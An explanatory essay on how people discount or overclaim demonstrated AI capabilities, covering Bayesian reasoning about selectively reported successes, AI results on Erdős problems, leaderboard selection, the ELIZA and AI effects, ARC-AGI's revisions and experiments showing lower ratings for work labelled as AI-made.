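# How people discount demonstrated AI capabilities, and how to test claims that AI is useful in security and software engineering

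## What a demonstration shows, and what it means to discount one

In May 2026 Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, wrote that the hype around Anthropic's new AI model, Mythos, was "primarily marketing". In the same post, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, he wrote that AI tools find security flaws in source code significantly better than any traditional code analyser did.

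The two statements are compatible because one is about whether Mythos is far ahead of earlier AI tools, and the other is about whether AI tools find real flaws. People arguing about AI often go wrong by treating doubt about one announcement as a judgment on the whole ability, or a proven ability as a reason to believe every announcement.

A demonstration is a public result, such as a proof, a working program or a list of software flaws, that someone offers as evidence that an AI system can do something. To discount a demonstration is to give it less weight than its presenters ask for, rightly or wrongly. One form of discounting, known as the AI effect, is to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Another is to give a result less weight because nobody has published the failed attempts, and a reader who does this may well be right.

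A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce text, including computer code. An agent is a language model that works in a loop: it issues a command, reads the result and picks the next command. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

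A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its owners never meant to allow, and an exploit is code or input that takes advantage of the flaw. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. A false positive is a reported flaw that turns out not to be one. Maintainers look after a project's code and decide what goes into it. A pull request is a proposed change to that code, submitted for review before a maintainer merges it.

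### From a correct output to a useful system

Someone who moves from "the system produced this" to "the system is useful" takes five steps, usually without noticing most of them:

1. The output is correct.
2. The system produced it.
3. The system would do so again.
4. The task stands for the ability that the presenter names.
5. The result is worth having.

Each form of discounting denies one of the claims that a demonstration supports. People who say that a human expert did the real work deny that the system produced the result. People who suspect that the seller picked the best run deny that it would happen again. Those who say "that never needed intelligence" deny that the task represents the ability, and those who say "nobody needed that" deny that the result is worth having. This grouping doesn't come from a published source. It is meant to keep the objections separate, though a few fit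 in two places. For example, the objection that the answer was already in the training data can mean either that the system copied the result or that the task tested memory.

Recent AI results in mathematics show why it can be hard to judge a capability from a demonstration. AI systems have solved some of the open questions left by Paul Erdős, a leading number theorist of the twentieth century. *FrontierMath Erdős* explains why announcements of these solutions are hard to interpret. Tom Adamczewski, who works at Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, wrote it with Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the main website for Erdős's problems. They start from complaints that the mathematician Terence Tao made in a 2026 lecture. "Successes are announced and failures are not", so nobody knows the success rate. The announcements often leave out the number of attempts and the computing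 cost. The users were probably skilled mathematicians who may have steered the search, and their prompts have not been published. It is also often unclear how much of a solution already existed in the literature.

These complaints are about who produced the result, whether it would happen again, and whether the task tested invention or recall, not about whether the proofs are correct. Cost also matters, since a proof that required very expensive computing may not be worth the price.

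Checking that an answer is correct can take more work than it seems to. Adamczewski and Bloom require every answer in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Their checking program accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the stated conjecture, using only a short list of permitted axioms. A rival project, First Proof, had thirty expert referees read 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. Referees can judge novelty and exposition, which a proof checker cannot, but their verdicts are subjective, and each new system needs a new round of refereeing.

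People can disagree about what even a machine-checked proof settles. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on all 353 formal statements of Erdős problems then available, and it resolved nine. By Adamczewski and Bloom's count, those nine statements belong to seven problems, of which the agent unambiguously resolved four. In one of the others, the word "density" had several possible readings; the agent settled two of them and left a third open. Both nine and four are accurate, so a reader who prefers to count problems rather than formal statements can cite four without claiming that nine is wrong.

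The last two steps depend on taste. When Epoch AI released *FrontierMath*, an earlier set of unsolved problems, its staff asked whether the Erdős problems that AI had solved by then were mathematically significant, and how hard humans had tried to solve them. A problem can stay open for fifty years because it is very hard or because nobody looked at it. The proof is equally correct either way, but only solving a very hard problem is much evidence of exceptional ability.

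### How much one success is worth

The suspicion that a presenter has shown only the best of many runs is the easiest objection to put into numbers. The tool is Bayes' rule, which says how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. Let $C$ be the hypothesis that the system has the ability and $S$ the success that the observer sees. In odds form the rule is

$$\frac{P(C \mid S)}{P(\text{not } C \mid S)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(S \mid C)}{P(S \mid \text{not } C)}$$

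The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the result is if the system has the ability than if it lacks it. A ratio of 1 means the result should not change anyone's mind.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a system has some ability, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a capable system always passes the test and an incapable one passes 5% of the time by luck. The presenters announce a single attempt in advance, and the system passes. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.05, or 20, so the odds become 20 to 9 and the probability rises to about 69%.

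Now suppose that the presenters ran the test 20 times and published one success without disclosing the other runs. An incapable system fails a single attempt with probability 0.95 and all 20 with probability $0.95^{20}$, about 0.36, so it produces at least one success about 64% of the time. A capable system still always produces one. The likelihood ratio is $1/(1 - 0.95^{20})$, about 1.56, and the probability that the system is capable rises only to about 15%.

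| Attempts, with only a success reported | Chance that an incapable system succeeds at least once | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the system is capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20 | 69% |
| 5 | 23% | 4.4 | 33% |
| 20 | 64% | 1.56 | 15% |
| 100 | 99% | 1.01 | 10% |

The observer sees one correct output in every row. An observer who knows about the 20 attempts and still reports 69% has made a mistake, so discounting for selection is sometimes required. This conclusion depends little on the assumption that a capable system never fails. If it succeeds only half the time, one announced success gives 53%, and the best of 20 attempts still gives 15%.

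The same arithmetic is familiar from medicine. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, derived the probability that a finding is true when $n$ independent teams test the same question and at least one reports a positive result:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{R(1-\beta^n)}{R + 1 - (1-\alpha)^n - R\beta^n}$$

Here $R$ is the prior odds, $\alpha$ the chance of a false success and $\beta$ the chance that a real effect goes undetected. Setting $R = 1/9$, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0$ reproduces the 69% and the 15%. In his example, a search for genes linked to schizophrenia, a single team's positive result raises the probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 12 in 10,000. If ten teams search and one of them gets a positive result, the probability rises to 1.5 in 10,000. In 2005 he also named artificial intelligence as a field whose methods were still experimental and where "only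 'best' results are reported".

Goodman and Greenland (2007) contested his title claim in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, arguing that his proof is partly circular because his model doesn't let any study supply more than modest evidence. They agreed that the probability of a hypothesis depends on much more than one significant result, and the example above relies only on that point.

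AI developers do select in this way. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by these votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked. They counted 27 private versions from Meta leading up to the release of Llama 4. Several of the authors work at Cohere, which competes with those companies and had its own models on the site. They disclose this, and say their complaint began when one of Cohere's models seemed to be shown to visitors too rarely.

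A high score picked from 27 tries is partly real, because some versions are better than others and choosing the best one is ordinary engineering. The rest is luck in the voting, and only that part should be discounted. An outsider who sees one score cannot tell how much of it is luck, so Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score permanently. They add that nothing guarantees that the ranked version is the one customers can use. If it isn't, the failure is at a different step, because the score might be repeatable but belongs to another product.

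Selection matters much less when success by luck is very unlikely. Twenty attempts ruin the evidence in the example because an incapable system succeeds by luck one time in twenty. If the figure were one in a million, the best of twenty hidden attempts would still carry a likelihood ratio of about 50,000, and the observer should end up almost certain. No system would produce a long formal proof of a famous conjecture by luck, so pointing to hidden failures is a weak reply to the claim that a system *can* produce one. It is still a strong reply to claims about how often the system can do so, or at what cost. Luck plays an intermediate role in vulnerability reports, since a tool that flags enough lines of code will sometimes flag a real flaw by accident.

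When a success might be luck, the natural remedy is to repeat the test. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007), a response to Ioannidis, shows that replication raises the probability that a finding is true. In the example, two announced successes in a row each multiply the odds by 20, which takes the observer from 10% to about 98%. But the two tests have to be independent. If the first success came from a leaked answer, a second run on the same problem will succeed for the same reason and add no evidence.

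### Overclaiming and the ELIZA effect

The opposite error is overclaiming, which means stating that a system can do more than the evidence shows. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, notes that researchers generally use the word for people who overstate their own methods, though his paper is mainly about the reverse fault of implying that current systems can do less than they can. His clearest example of overclaiming in the research literature is a prominent 2018 paper that announced human parity in machine translation. He thinks it severely overstated the achievement, compared with what most people would expect of a human-level translator. In terms of the five steps, the paper treated good scores on a particular test as if they showed a much broader ability.

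An observer can also read too much into a program even when nobody has overclaimed. This is the ELIZA effect, named after a program that Weizenbaum (1966) described in *ELIZA*. ELIZA held typed conversations like a psychotherapist. It scanned each sentence for a keyword, split the sentence using a template attached to that keyword, and rejoined the pieces with a stock phrase. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could find "you" and "me", drop everything before "you", swap the pronouns and print "What makes you think I hate you". The rule works the same way for any word between "you" and "me".

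Weizenbaum chose psychotherapy because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes the therapist has some purpose in asking. People typing to ELIZA made the same assumption. Weizenbaum wrote that the knowledge and insight they credited to ELIZA were "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

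Weizenbaum described the opposite reaction in the same paper. Once somebody explains a program in plain language, the observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves it from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. Weizenbaum wanted his readers to do this with ELIZA, and in that case it was justified. The explanation showed that a program with no understanding of the subject would produce much the same conversation, so the likelihood ratio of a fluent transcript was close to 1. The inference doesn't hold in general, because many mechanisms are both easy to understand and effective. An explanation lowers the value of a result as evidence of an ability only if it shows that a system without the ability would have produced the same result.

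### Stating the criterion in advance

An objection can sound equally reasonable whether the objector has thought hard about the evidence or simply dislikes the conclusion. To tell the difference, it helps to ask whether they would have accepted this result if asked beforehand, and what result they would accept now.

In the example, the observer expects a success with probability 14.5% (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05). A success would raise the observer's belief in the ability from 10% to 69%, and a failure would lower it to zero, because the example assumes that a capable system never fails. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes average out to the original 10%. Any coherent set of beliefs must balance in this way, so if a failure would have counted against the ability, a success has to count for it, at least a little. An objector who would have cited a failure as proof of weakness therefore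 can't consistently call the success meaningless.

The test has to allow for what people learn after a demonstration. Suppose an objector agrees in advance that solving a certain problem would count, then finds the full solution on a web page that the developers had used for training. The objector can fairly withdraw the agreement, because this is a new fact about the demonstration and everyone would have agreed beforehand that a copied answer should not count. That justification is missing if the facts stay the same and the objector changes the requirement, for example by deciding after the problem is solved that only *posing* it would be impressive.

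The second question reveals which objectors can name no result at all. Some of them hold a philosophical position, for example that no behaviour could ever show understanding. That view is respectable, but it gives no reason to discount one result more than another, and it doesn't help predict whether the system will find the bug. Others have just not thought about it, and asking them prompts them to.

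Both questions work far better when people answer them in writing before the result, since few can say honestly afterwards what they would have said before. Bloom did write his answers down. He had criticised the use of problems from his own website as a measure of AI progress, because they vary hugely in difficulty and many of those AI had solved were obscure and could be solved with straightforward changes to well-known techniques. He exempted three, including the unit distance conjecture, which had been the subject of numerous papers, and called their solution by AI a watershed. He then picked the problems for a benchmark of 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026, choosing only those whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a human had produced it.

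Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, and the others scored zero. According to the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by 29 October, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Anyone who wants to discount those solutions now has to explain what was wrong with the list in August. Bloom had allowed beforehand for one explanation, that some of the problems might turn out to have surprisingly simple solutions.

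However, the 17 are not a success rate, because only Epoch AI's scored runs come with a full record of the failures. Epoch AI keeps solutions from those runs separate from solutions produced with larger budgets, with different harnesses or by outside teams.

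## Redefining the ability after a machine has shown it

Unlike Bloom, most people who judge AI don't write down beforehand what would change their minds. So when a machine does something new, they can decide that the task never needed intelligence. AI researchers have complained about this habit, called the AI effect, for about half a century.

### The first statements

The most quoted complaint about this comes from *Machines Who Think*, McCorduck's history of AI (1979). McCorduck wrote that every time somebody made a computer do something new, such as play good checkers, "there was chorus of critics to say, 'That's not thinking'" (as quoted in Daring Fireball's *The AI Effect*, 2016). The sentence names no critics, and it may not have been in the 1979 edition, since writers who quote it usually cite the 2004 one. McCorduck also took a side in the dispute, since she regarded what AI programs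 do as a form of thinking, though mostly not the human form.

People usually quote the computer scientist Larry Tesler as saying "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", and call this Tesler's theorem. In *CV*, a web page listing his sayings and inventions, Tesler dates the remark to about 1970 and says his actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". This account relies on his memory decades later. Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* brought the usual wording to a wide audience in 1979.

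The usual version is about the name of a research field, and it is close to a truism, because researchers work on unsolved problems and finished work becomes ordinary software. In the original, Tesler was accusing people of redefining intelligence. He explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they have to say that whatever a machine or an animal can do is something else.

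Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, blamed his own profession. *Why We Keep Moving the Goalposts on Artificial Intelligence* (Gustafson, Goldberg and Gustafson, 2024) quotes him as saying that once researchers understand how some part of AI works, it "stops being magical" and they dismiss it as "just a computation". The remark comes from a March 2002 article in *Wired*. In MIT Technology Review's *Lord of the Robots*, he pointed out that robotics and AI had entered everyday life, though less dramatically than earlier visionaries had predicted.

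McCorduck blamed the redefinition on critics, Tesler on people who want humans to be special, and Brooks on researchers who had seen how the machine worked. All three were sympathetic to AI, and none offered data.

### Chess before and after the machines won

Chess is the usual example of the AI effect, though its history fits only partly. In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, argued that chess would require artificial intelligence, because a machine that examined every possible line of play would have to check about $10^{120}$ of them. Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer, later predicted that a computer would be world champion by 1967. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus ridiculed such forecasts in 1965 and said that no computer could yet play a decent game.

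Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, then arranged a match between Dreyfus and a program called Mac Hack, and Dreyfus lost. Dreyfus complained that he had never said a computer would *never* play chess. Papert had understood him differently, and wrote in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that there was "nothing but muddle" in Dreyfus's explanation of why machines can play checkers but cannot play chess. If Dreyfus was right about his own words, his loss didn't refute anything he had claimed, which shows why it is necessary to check what a critic originally required before accusing them of changing it.

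Bolter (1984) reported that chess programs could by then beat any amateur, and that AI programmers found chess "too mechanical and specialized" and wanted their machines to do something else. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until thirteen years later. These programmers had little reason to belittle what machines could do, since they were writing AI programs themselves.

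After Deep Blue won its chess match in 1997, critics objected that it had relied on brute force. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* later grouped chess with checkers and the quiz show *Jeopardy*, and suggested that we should marvel at how much the machines do "without any genuine intelligence". By contrast, Metanexus' *How Deep is Blue?* reports that the match thrilled the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who both later wrote books predicting that computers would surpass humans within a few decades.

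These are different people speaking at different times. If new critics speak up after each success, critics as a group will seem to keep changing their requirement even if no individual does. To show that individuals change theirs, researchers would need an experiment, or a survey that questions the same people before and after a success.

### The Stanford experiments

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, psychologists at Stanford, published the best-known experiments in 2023. According to *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023), they had noticed that conversations about the victories of AlphaGo, a program that beat the best players of the board game Go, drifted to what AI could not yet do. They ran five studies with 5,111 participants in all.

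In their first study, Santoro and Monin listed ten human attributes that they thought people share with AI, including using language, using logic, doing computations, remembering things and recognising faces. They listed ten more that they thought were distinctively human, including having beliefs, a personality, a sense of humour, morals and relationships. About 200 people then rated how capable humans and AI are of each. They rated humans higher on all twenty, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

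In the second study, about 800 people read either "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or an article about the remarkable attributes of trees, with half assigned to each. Everyone then rated how essential each of the twenty attributes is to being human. People who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than people who had read about trees did. Santoro and Monin had also expected the AI group to rate the shared attributes as less essential, but this did not happen.

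The effect persisted when the remaining studies tested two other explanations. One was that any article that leads readers to think of a non-human thing as a person would have the same effect. The other was that participants had guessed what the experimenters hoped to find and responded accordingly, which psychologists call demand. In the last study, just mentioning that AI was advancing was enough to produce the effect.

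Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin note that the studies took place in the months before ChatGPT became widely known. They wonder whether people who now use such tools routinely still feel threatened. Monin told Simmons that the effect is probably growing. Nobody has repeated the studies on the same people since, so they can't show whether the effect has changed.

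They also measured something different from what McCorduck and Tesler described. Participants said what is essential to being human, but were not asked whether AlphaGo plays well, whether its play shows intelligence, or whether they would trust a program's output. A person can come to think that love matters more to human nature and still judge AI systems accurately.

If people protected human uniqueness in the way Tesler described, they would also have put less weight on logic and language once machines had them, but they didn't. The most careful evidence for an "AI effect" therefore supports the milder claim that people who hear about AI put more weight on what it seems to lack.

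### Which technologies Americans call AI

Gustafson and colleagues report a poll meant to show the older version of the effect, in which people stop calling a technology AI once it becomes commonplace. In November 2023, their research firm, XandY, asked 1,527 American adults which technologies they consider AI. It did not publish the results until December 2024.

| Technology | Share who call it AI |
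|---|---|
| Chatbots | 61% |
| Virtual assistants | 60% |
| Humanoid robots that can converse | 58% |
| Spelling and grammar checkers | 39% |
| Language translation tools | 38% |
| Navigation apps | 31% |

Gustafson and colleagues conclude that the label "real AI" keeps moving to newer and less familiar technologies. A single poll can't show that the label moved, because that would require an earlier poll in which more people called navigation apps AI. Many of the respondents may never have thought of a spelling checker as AI.

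The figures don't follow familiarity very closely either. If familiarity made people stop calling a machine AI, a humanoid robot that can hold a conversation should have scored well above a phone's virtual assistant, because hardly anyone owns such a robot and millions of people had talked to an assistant for years. The robot scored two points lower, which is about the poll's margin of error. A simpler reading is that people say "AI" when a machine talks to them. Whether they call a route planner AI is weak evidence of whether they think it finds good routes.

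### Why people might redefine an ability

Santoro and Monin favour an explanation from social identity theory, which holds that people define their own group by contrast with other groups. If AI counts as another group, its progress threatens what makes humans distinct, and people respond by changing what they value about being human.

*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (2025) tests this more directly, in three experiments with 920 participants. In the first, 240 people read that robots such as ChatGPT have a high level of agency (the capacity to think and act), read that robots have little of it, or read nothing. They then rated seven abilities, such as planning and communication, from 1 ("more essential for robots") to 7 ("more essential for humans"). The average rating was 4.65 among people who read about capable robots, 5.01 among those who read nothing and 5.20 among those who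 read about weak robots. The first two averages differ by 0.46 standard deviations, a moderate effect.

The second experiment, with 350 people, also measured how threatened participants felt by asking how much they agreed with statements such as that robots blur the boundary between humans and machines. Agreement averaged 5.10 out of 7 after the text about capable robots and 4.09 after the other text, a large difference. Feeling threatened statistically accounted for part of the lower rating of agency, but the estimate was small (−0.082) and its 95% confidence interval (−0.179 to −0.008) only just excluded zero. The third experiment manipulated the threat itself, and the results again pointed to threat as a cause of the lower ratings.

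This resembles the demotion that Santoro and Monin expected but did not find, though the scale may have produced it. Participants rated whether an ability was more essential to humans *or to robots*, so someone who had just read that robots plan well could move towards the middle because planning now seemed essential to robots too, without thinking it any less important to humans. Santoro and Monin avoided this problem by asking about humans alone.

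Other experiments suggest that people sometimes give up the claim to human uniqueness instead of defending it. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, found that after exposure to language models, people considered mental attributes less unique to humans but rated their own minds more highly. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that AI with social and emotional abilities led people to see other humans as less human, but that people instead contrasted humans with the AI when its abilities were incompatible with human ones. The uniqueness motive seems to matter in art, where *Defending humankind* found a stronger bias against work labelled as AI-made among people who believe that only humans are creative. Learning about AI may therefore sharpen or blur the line people draw between humans and machines, and it isn't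 yet clear what determines which.

According to Brooks, a result stops seeming intelligent once we know how the machine produced it. Weizenbaum expected people to react the same way once ELIZA was explained to them. Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, applied the argument to human talent in *Why People Think Computers Can't*, suggesting that people's "gifts" might be little more than tricks of a higher-order expertise. If he is right, a full explanation of a composer's mind would disappoint us too, but that would not be evidence that the composer lacks ability.

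Loss of mystery has little experimental support. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, a conference poster, had 529 people rate the mental capacities of language models. They gave ChatGPT more capacity for thinking than infants, animals or robots, and less than adults. Ratings did not differ between people who had read a news story describing the models in human terms and those who had read one using a computational metaphor. *Portraying large language models as machines, tools, or companions* found that short videos presenting the models as companions led people to ascribe greater mental capacities to them. Neither experiment tests Brooks's idea properly, because calling a model a machine doesn't explain how it works. A better test would teach people how the model works and compare their judgements of the same output before and after.

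### When the task was only a proxy

Redefining an ability after a machine has shown it can be a quirk of psychology, but it can also be the correct response to evidence. When people discussed machine intelligence, they usually used chess as a proxy for a general ability to reason and plan, because every good player they had met was a person who had that ability. If a machine plays chess well without that ability, the proxy has failed and we need another one.

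An observer who accepted Shannon's argument in 1950 might have given a machine without general intelligence a 5% chance of ever winning at chess. If a machine with general intelligence would certainly win, a victory is 20 times as likely with general intelligence as without it. This likelihood ratio of 20 makes a victory strong evidence of general intelligence. Deep Blue then won by searching enormous numbers of positions, and it could do nothing else. The observer now knows that a machine without general intelligence can win, so the ratio falls towards 1. It is fair for the observer to treat a chess victory as weaker evidence than before, because they have learned something new about the test.

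People who argue that chess skill isn't a sign of general intelligence often ignore the limits of that argument. Deep Blue still plays chess extremely well, and someone who wants to analyse a chess position has no reason to care whether the program also understands poetry. Similarly, the flaws a program finds in software can be real even if the program isn't intelligent in any deeper sense.

The objection also needs evidence that the machine lacks the ability. This was easy to show for Deep Blue, which was useless outside chess. It is much harder to argue that a system which writes software, proves theorems and translates Russian has passed each test by some narrow trick. An objector may be right about one of these tasks, but the explanation that worked for Deep Blue doesn't automatically apply to the others.

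Turing's test has a similar weakness. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as thinking if a questioner cannot tell it from a human in a typed conversation. The New Atlantis objects that he never argued for the premise that passing the test shows thought. People credited the chatbot ELIZA with insight it did not have, which gives the objection some support. A critic who stops trusting the test after a chatbot passes it may simply have noticed that nobody had established the link between passing and thinking.

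Some critics have never relied on any test. One, writing in The American Scholar, cites the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace's remark that a computer "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". He thinks this explains why computers keep performing feats that seem to show thinking, without actually thinking. He has given the same answer to every feat, so it would be unfair to accuse him of redefining thinking after each one.

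### ARC-AGI, a test revised twice

The clearest recent example of deliberate revision is ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version in a 2019 paper, where he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this definition, a chess program shows skill but not much intelligence, because its designers put so much effort into one game. Each task in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find most of these puzzles easy, and memorised knowledge was supposed to be of little help.

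A university teacher who blogs under the name gus1365199, in *Summits and Goalposts*, defends the later revisions and gives the history below.

| Version | Release | What it was meant to measure | How fast scores rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Efficiency in acquiring new skills | About 5% in 2019, about 80% in late 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Early 2025 | Interpreting symbols, combining rules and applying them | Near human level in about a year |
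| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Exploring, modelling an environment, setting goals and planning | Still below 1% in spring 2026 |

The second version came out within months of the first high score, which OpenAI's o3 model achieved. The earlier versions presented finished puzzles, but the third is interactive, and the solver has to explore an unfamiliar environment and work out the goal. When gus1365199 wrote, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on it and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, and the essay treats closing that gap as the next challenge. Newer models have since scored higher.

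A test can reveal the absence of an ability much better than its presence. So when a system does well on a test of intelligence, it can be reasonable to build another test instead of calling the system intelligent, even though this may look like an evasion.

Suppose a system with general intelligence would certainly pass a test, and a system without it would pass 95% of the time because engineers can build special tools for the test. An observer who starts with a 10% probability that a system has general intelligence should drop to zero if it fails, but rise only to 10.5% if it passes. The makers of ARC-AGI can therefore consistently treat a low score as strong evidence against general intelligence and a high score as weak evidence for it, if they believe the 95% figure. They would have to state that belief before a system gets a high score, and anyone who holds it should never have been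 very impressed by the test.

### Revising a test with reasons and without them

gus1365199 borrows from Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science, to separate fair revision from moving the goalposts. When planets did not appear where Earth-centred astronomy predicted, astronomers kept adding small circles to the orbits, which explained old observations but predicted nothing new. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, astronomers proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be. Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune. This revision also protected a theory from an awkward fact, but it made a new prediction that could have been wrong.

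By this standard, each new version of ARC-AGI is a prediction that systems which solved the last version will fail at something people find easy. The prediction came true at least for the third version, which supports Chollet. This support is weaker than it seems, because anyone who builds a test after studying the current models can choose tasks that those models fail. A low score at release is then better evidence of how the designer chose the tasks than of a missing ability. Designers still have some of this freedom even though the tasks must be easy for people.

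Revising the test can be reasonable, but its makers still need to explain o3's result on the first version. If that version measured how efficiently a system acquires skills, o3 had some of that efficiency, and they should say how much. If o3 passed without it, they should explain how, as anyone can explain how Deep Blue won at chess. The essay doesn't say which happened, and the old result may deserve more credit than it gets.

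Some revisions make explicit a requirement that people already applied to other people without noticing. In a seminar that gus1365199 taught, a student who had made friends online said that the possibility of befriending an AI had clarified what those friendships involved. If one of the friends were travelling nearby, they would expect to meet, and it would hurt if the friend didn't get in touch.

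Someone who introduces a new requirement after a machine succeeds should apply it to humans as well. A rule against copying, for example, should also disqualify many students. Simmons reports that Monin is impatient with the refrain that AI is "just mimicry and pattern matching", because humans also learn by imitation and rely on faulty shortcuts.

Philosophers are having a similar argument about whether AI can be creative. Many theorists hold that creativity requires conscious intention. In 2010 the philosopher Berys Gaut imagined someone who knocks over a set of paints, which spill onto a canvas and happen to form a beautiful picture, and he concluded that this person has not been creative. Theorists who now use the same condition to deny that AI is creative may be mistaken, but they didn't invent it in response to AI.

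In *Creativity Reconsidered*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) argue for dropping the condition. They point out that it rests mostly on intuitions about how people use the word "creative", and that people now use the word for AI. Their evidence includes a sharp rise in the phrase "creative AI" in books from about 2017, though they concede that some of the writers who used it may have been denying that such a thing exists. This revision favours the machine, but it needs reasons just as much as a revision against the machine would, because a change in how people talk could be a widely shared mistake.

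Pearson and colleagues offer a replacement, in which calling something creative means inferring that its internal organisation gives it the ability to produce new, valuable and surprising things, including in circumstances that haven't arisen. Intention is good evidence of this ability in people, but other evidence is possible. The spilled paint still doesn't count as creative, because knocking over the pots again would almost certainly make a mess.

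## Rating the same work lower when it is labelled as AI-made

Researchers can test whether people think less of the same picture or code when they hear that AI made it, without first agreeing on what "creative" means. They tell a random half of the participants that a person made the work and the other half that AI did, then ask everyone to rate it. Because everyone judges the same work and chance decides who hears which label, if the two average ratings differ by more than luck would explain, the label caused the difference.

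Label experiments give the clearest evidence of discounting because people rate the same work under different labels, so differences in quality can't explain the lower rating. If maintainers reject more pull requests from AI agents than from people, by contrast, the agents may write worse code. A label experiment can't show by itself that the lower rating was a mistake, though, because a label can give people accurate information that they can't see in the work.

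### Art and the belief that only people create

*Defending humankind* reports the four best-known experiments on art, with 1,708 participants in all. People liked the same artwork less, found it less creative and felt less awe when the label said that AI had made it. The researchers think it inspired less awe because it seemed less creative. Guanzhong Du, one of the researchers, says in UBC's *People dislike AI art because it threatens their humanity* (2023) that people preferred the work labelled as human whichever one a human had really made, so an ability to recognise AI art can't explain the preference.

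People who believe that only humans are creative show a stronger bias, which fits Santoro and Monin's idea that people are defending something about being human. But the researchers measured this belief rather than assigning it, so people who hold it may differ from others in ways that better explain the bias. PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* (2023) notes that the experiments did not establish why these people rate AI art lower, and that all participants came from two Western countries.

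People may also rate AI-made work lower for a less defensive reason. *New psychology research reveals why people prefer human-created artwork to AI-created artwork* (Dolan, 2023) reports on separate experiments which suggest that the story behind a work and the effort it seems to have taken play a large part in this preference. Someone who values a painting partly because a person laboured over it can value it less after learning that nobody did, without misjudging the picture.

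### Stories, poems and essays

The largest set of label experiments is about creative writing. For *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants. They typically gave participants a short piece by ChatGPT and told them either that AI had written it or that a person had. The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school. A story that would otherwise get 5 out of 7 would lose about 0.3 points.

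A single experiment can easily miss an effect of this size. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), an early preprint, reported that disclosure had no meaningful effect on some kinds of writing. Some of the 16 later experiments also found no significant drop on some of their measures. The penalty is clear only when all the results are combined, so one small experiment is weak evidence for or against it.

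Raj and his co-authors then tried to find out what makes the penalty larger or smaller, mostly without success. Asking readers to judge a piece's objective quality instead of its artistry did not change the penalty, nor did giving them an article about AI's impressive abilities. Giving the AI a name and a human appearance seemed to increase the penalty in one experiment, but two further attempts did not reproduce this.

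In the last experiment, the researchers used short stories that had won a writing competition between 2018 and 2022 and were presumably written without AI. Readers who believed AI had written a story rated its appeal 0.393 points lower than readers who believed a person had. The drop was almost the same, 0.390 points, among readers who believed a person had written it with AI's help. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that readers were just estimating quality. If they were worried that AI writes badly, a human author should have made the drop smaller.

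The researchers think perceived authenticity explains the penalty, because ratings of how authentic a piece felt statistically accounted for it in every experiment that measured them. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because readers rated authenticity after seeing the label, and someone who already likes a story less because of the label may call it inauthentic for that reason.

The amount of help mattered more in *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect* (2024), an experiment on argumentative essays and creative stories. Disclosing AI assistance lowered the average quality rating for both, especially when the AI had generated new content.

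Readers can rate AI writing highly when they don't know AI wrote it. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, gave non-expert readers poems by ChatGPT and by famous poets. The readers were more likely to think a person had written the AI poems than the human ones, and they rated the AI poems higher. Telling readers that AI had written a poem lowered its ratings.

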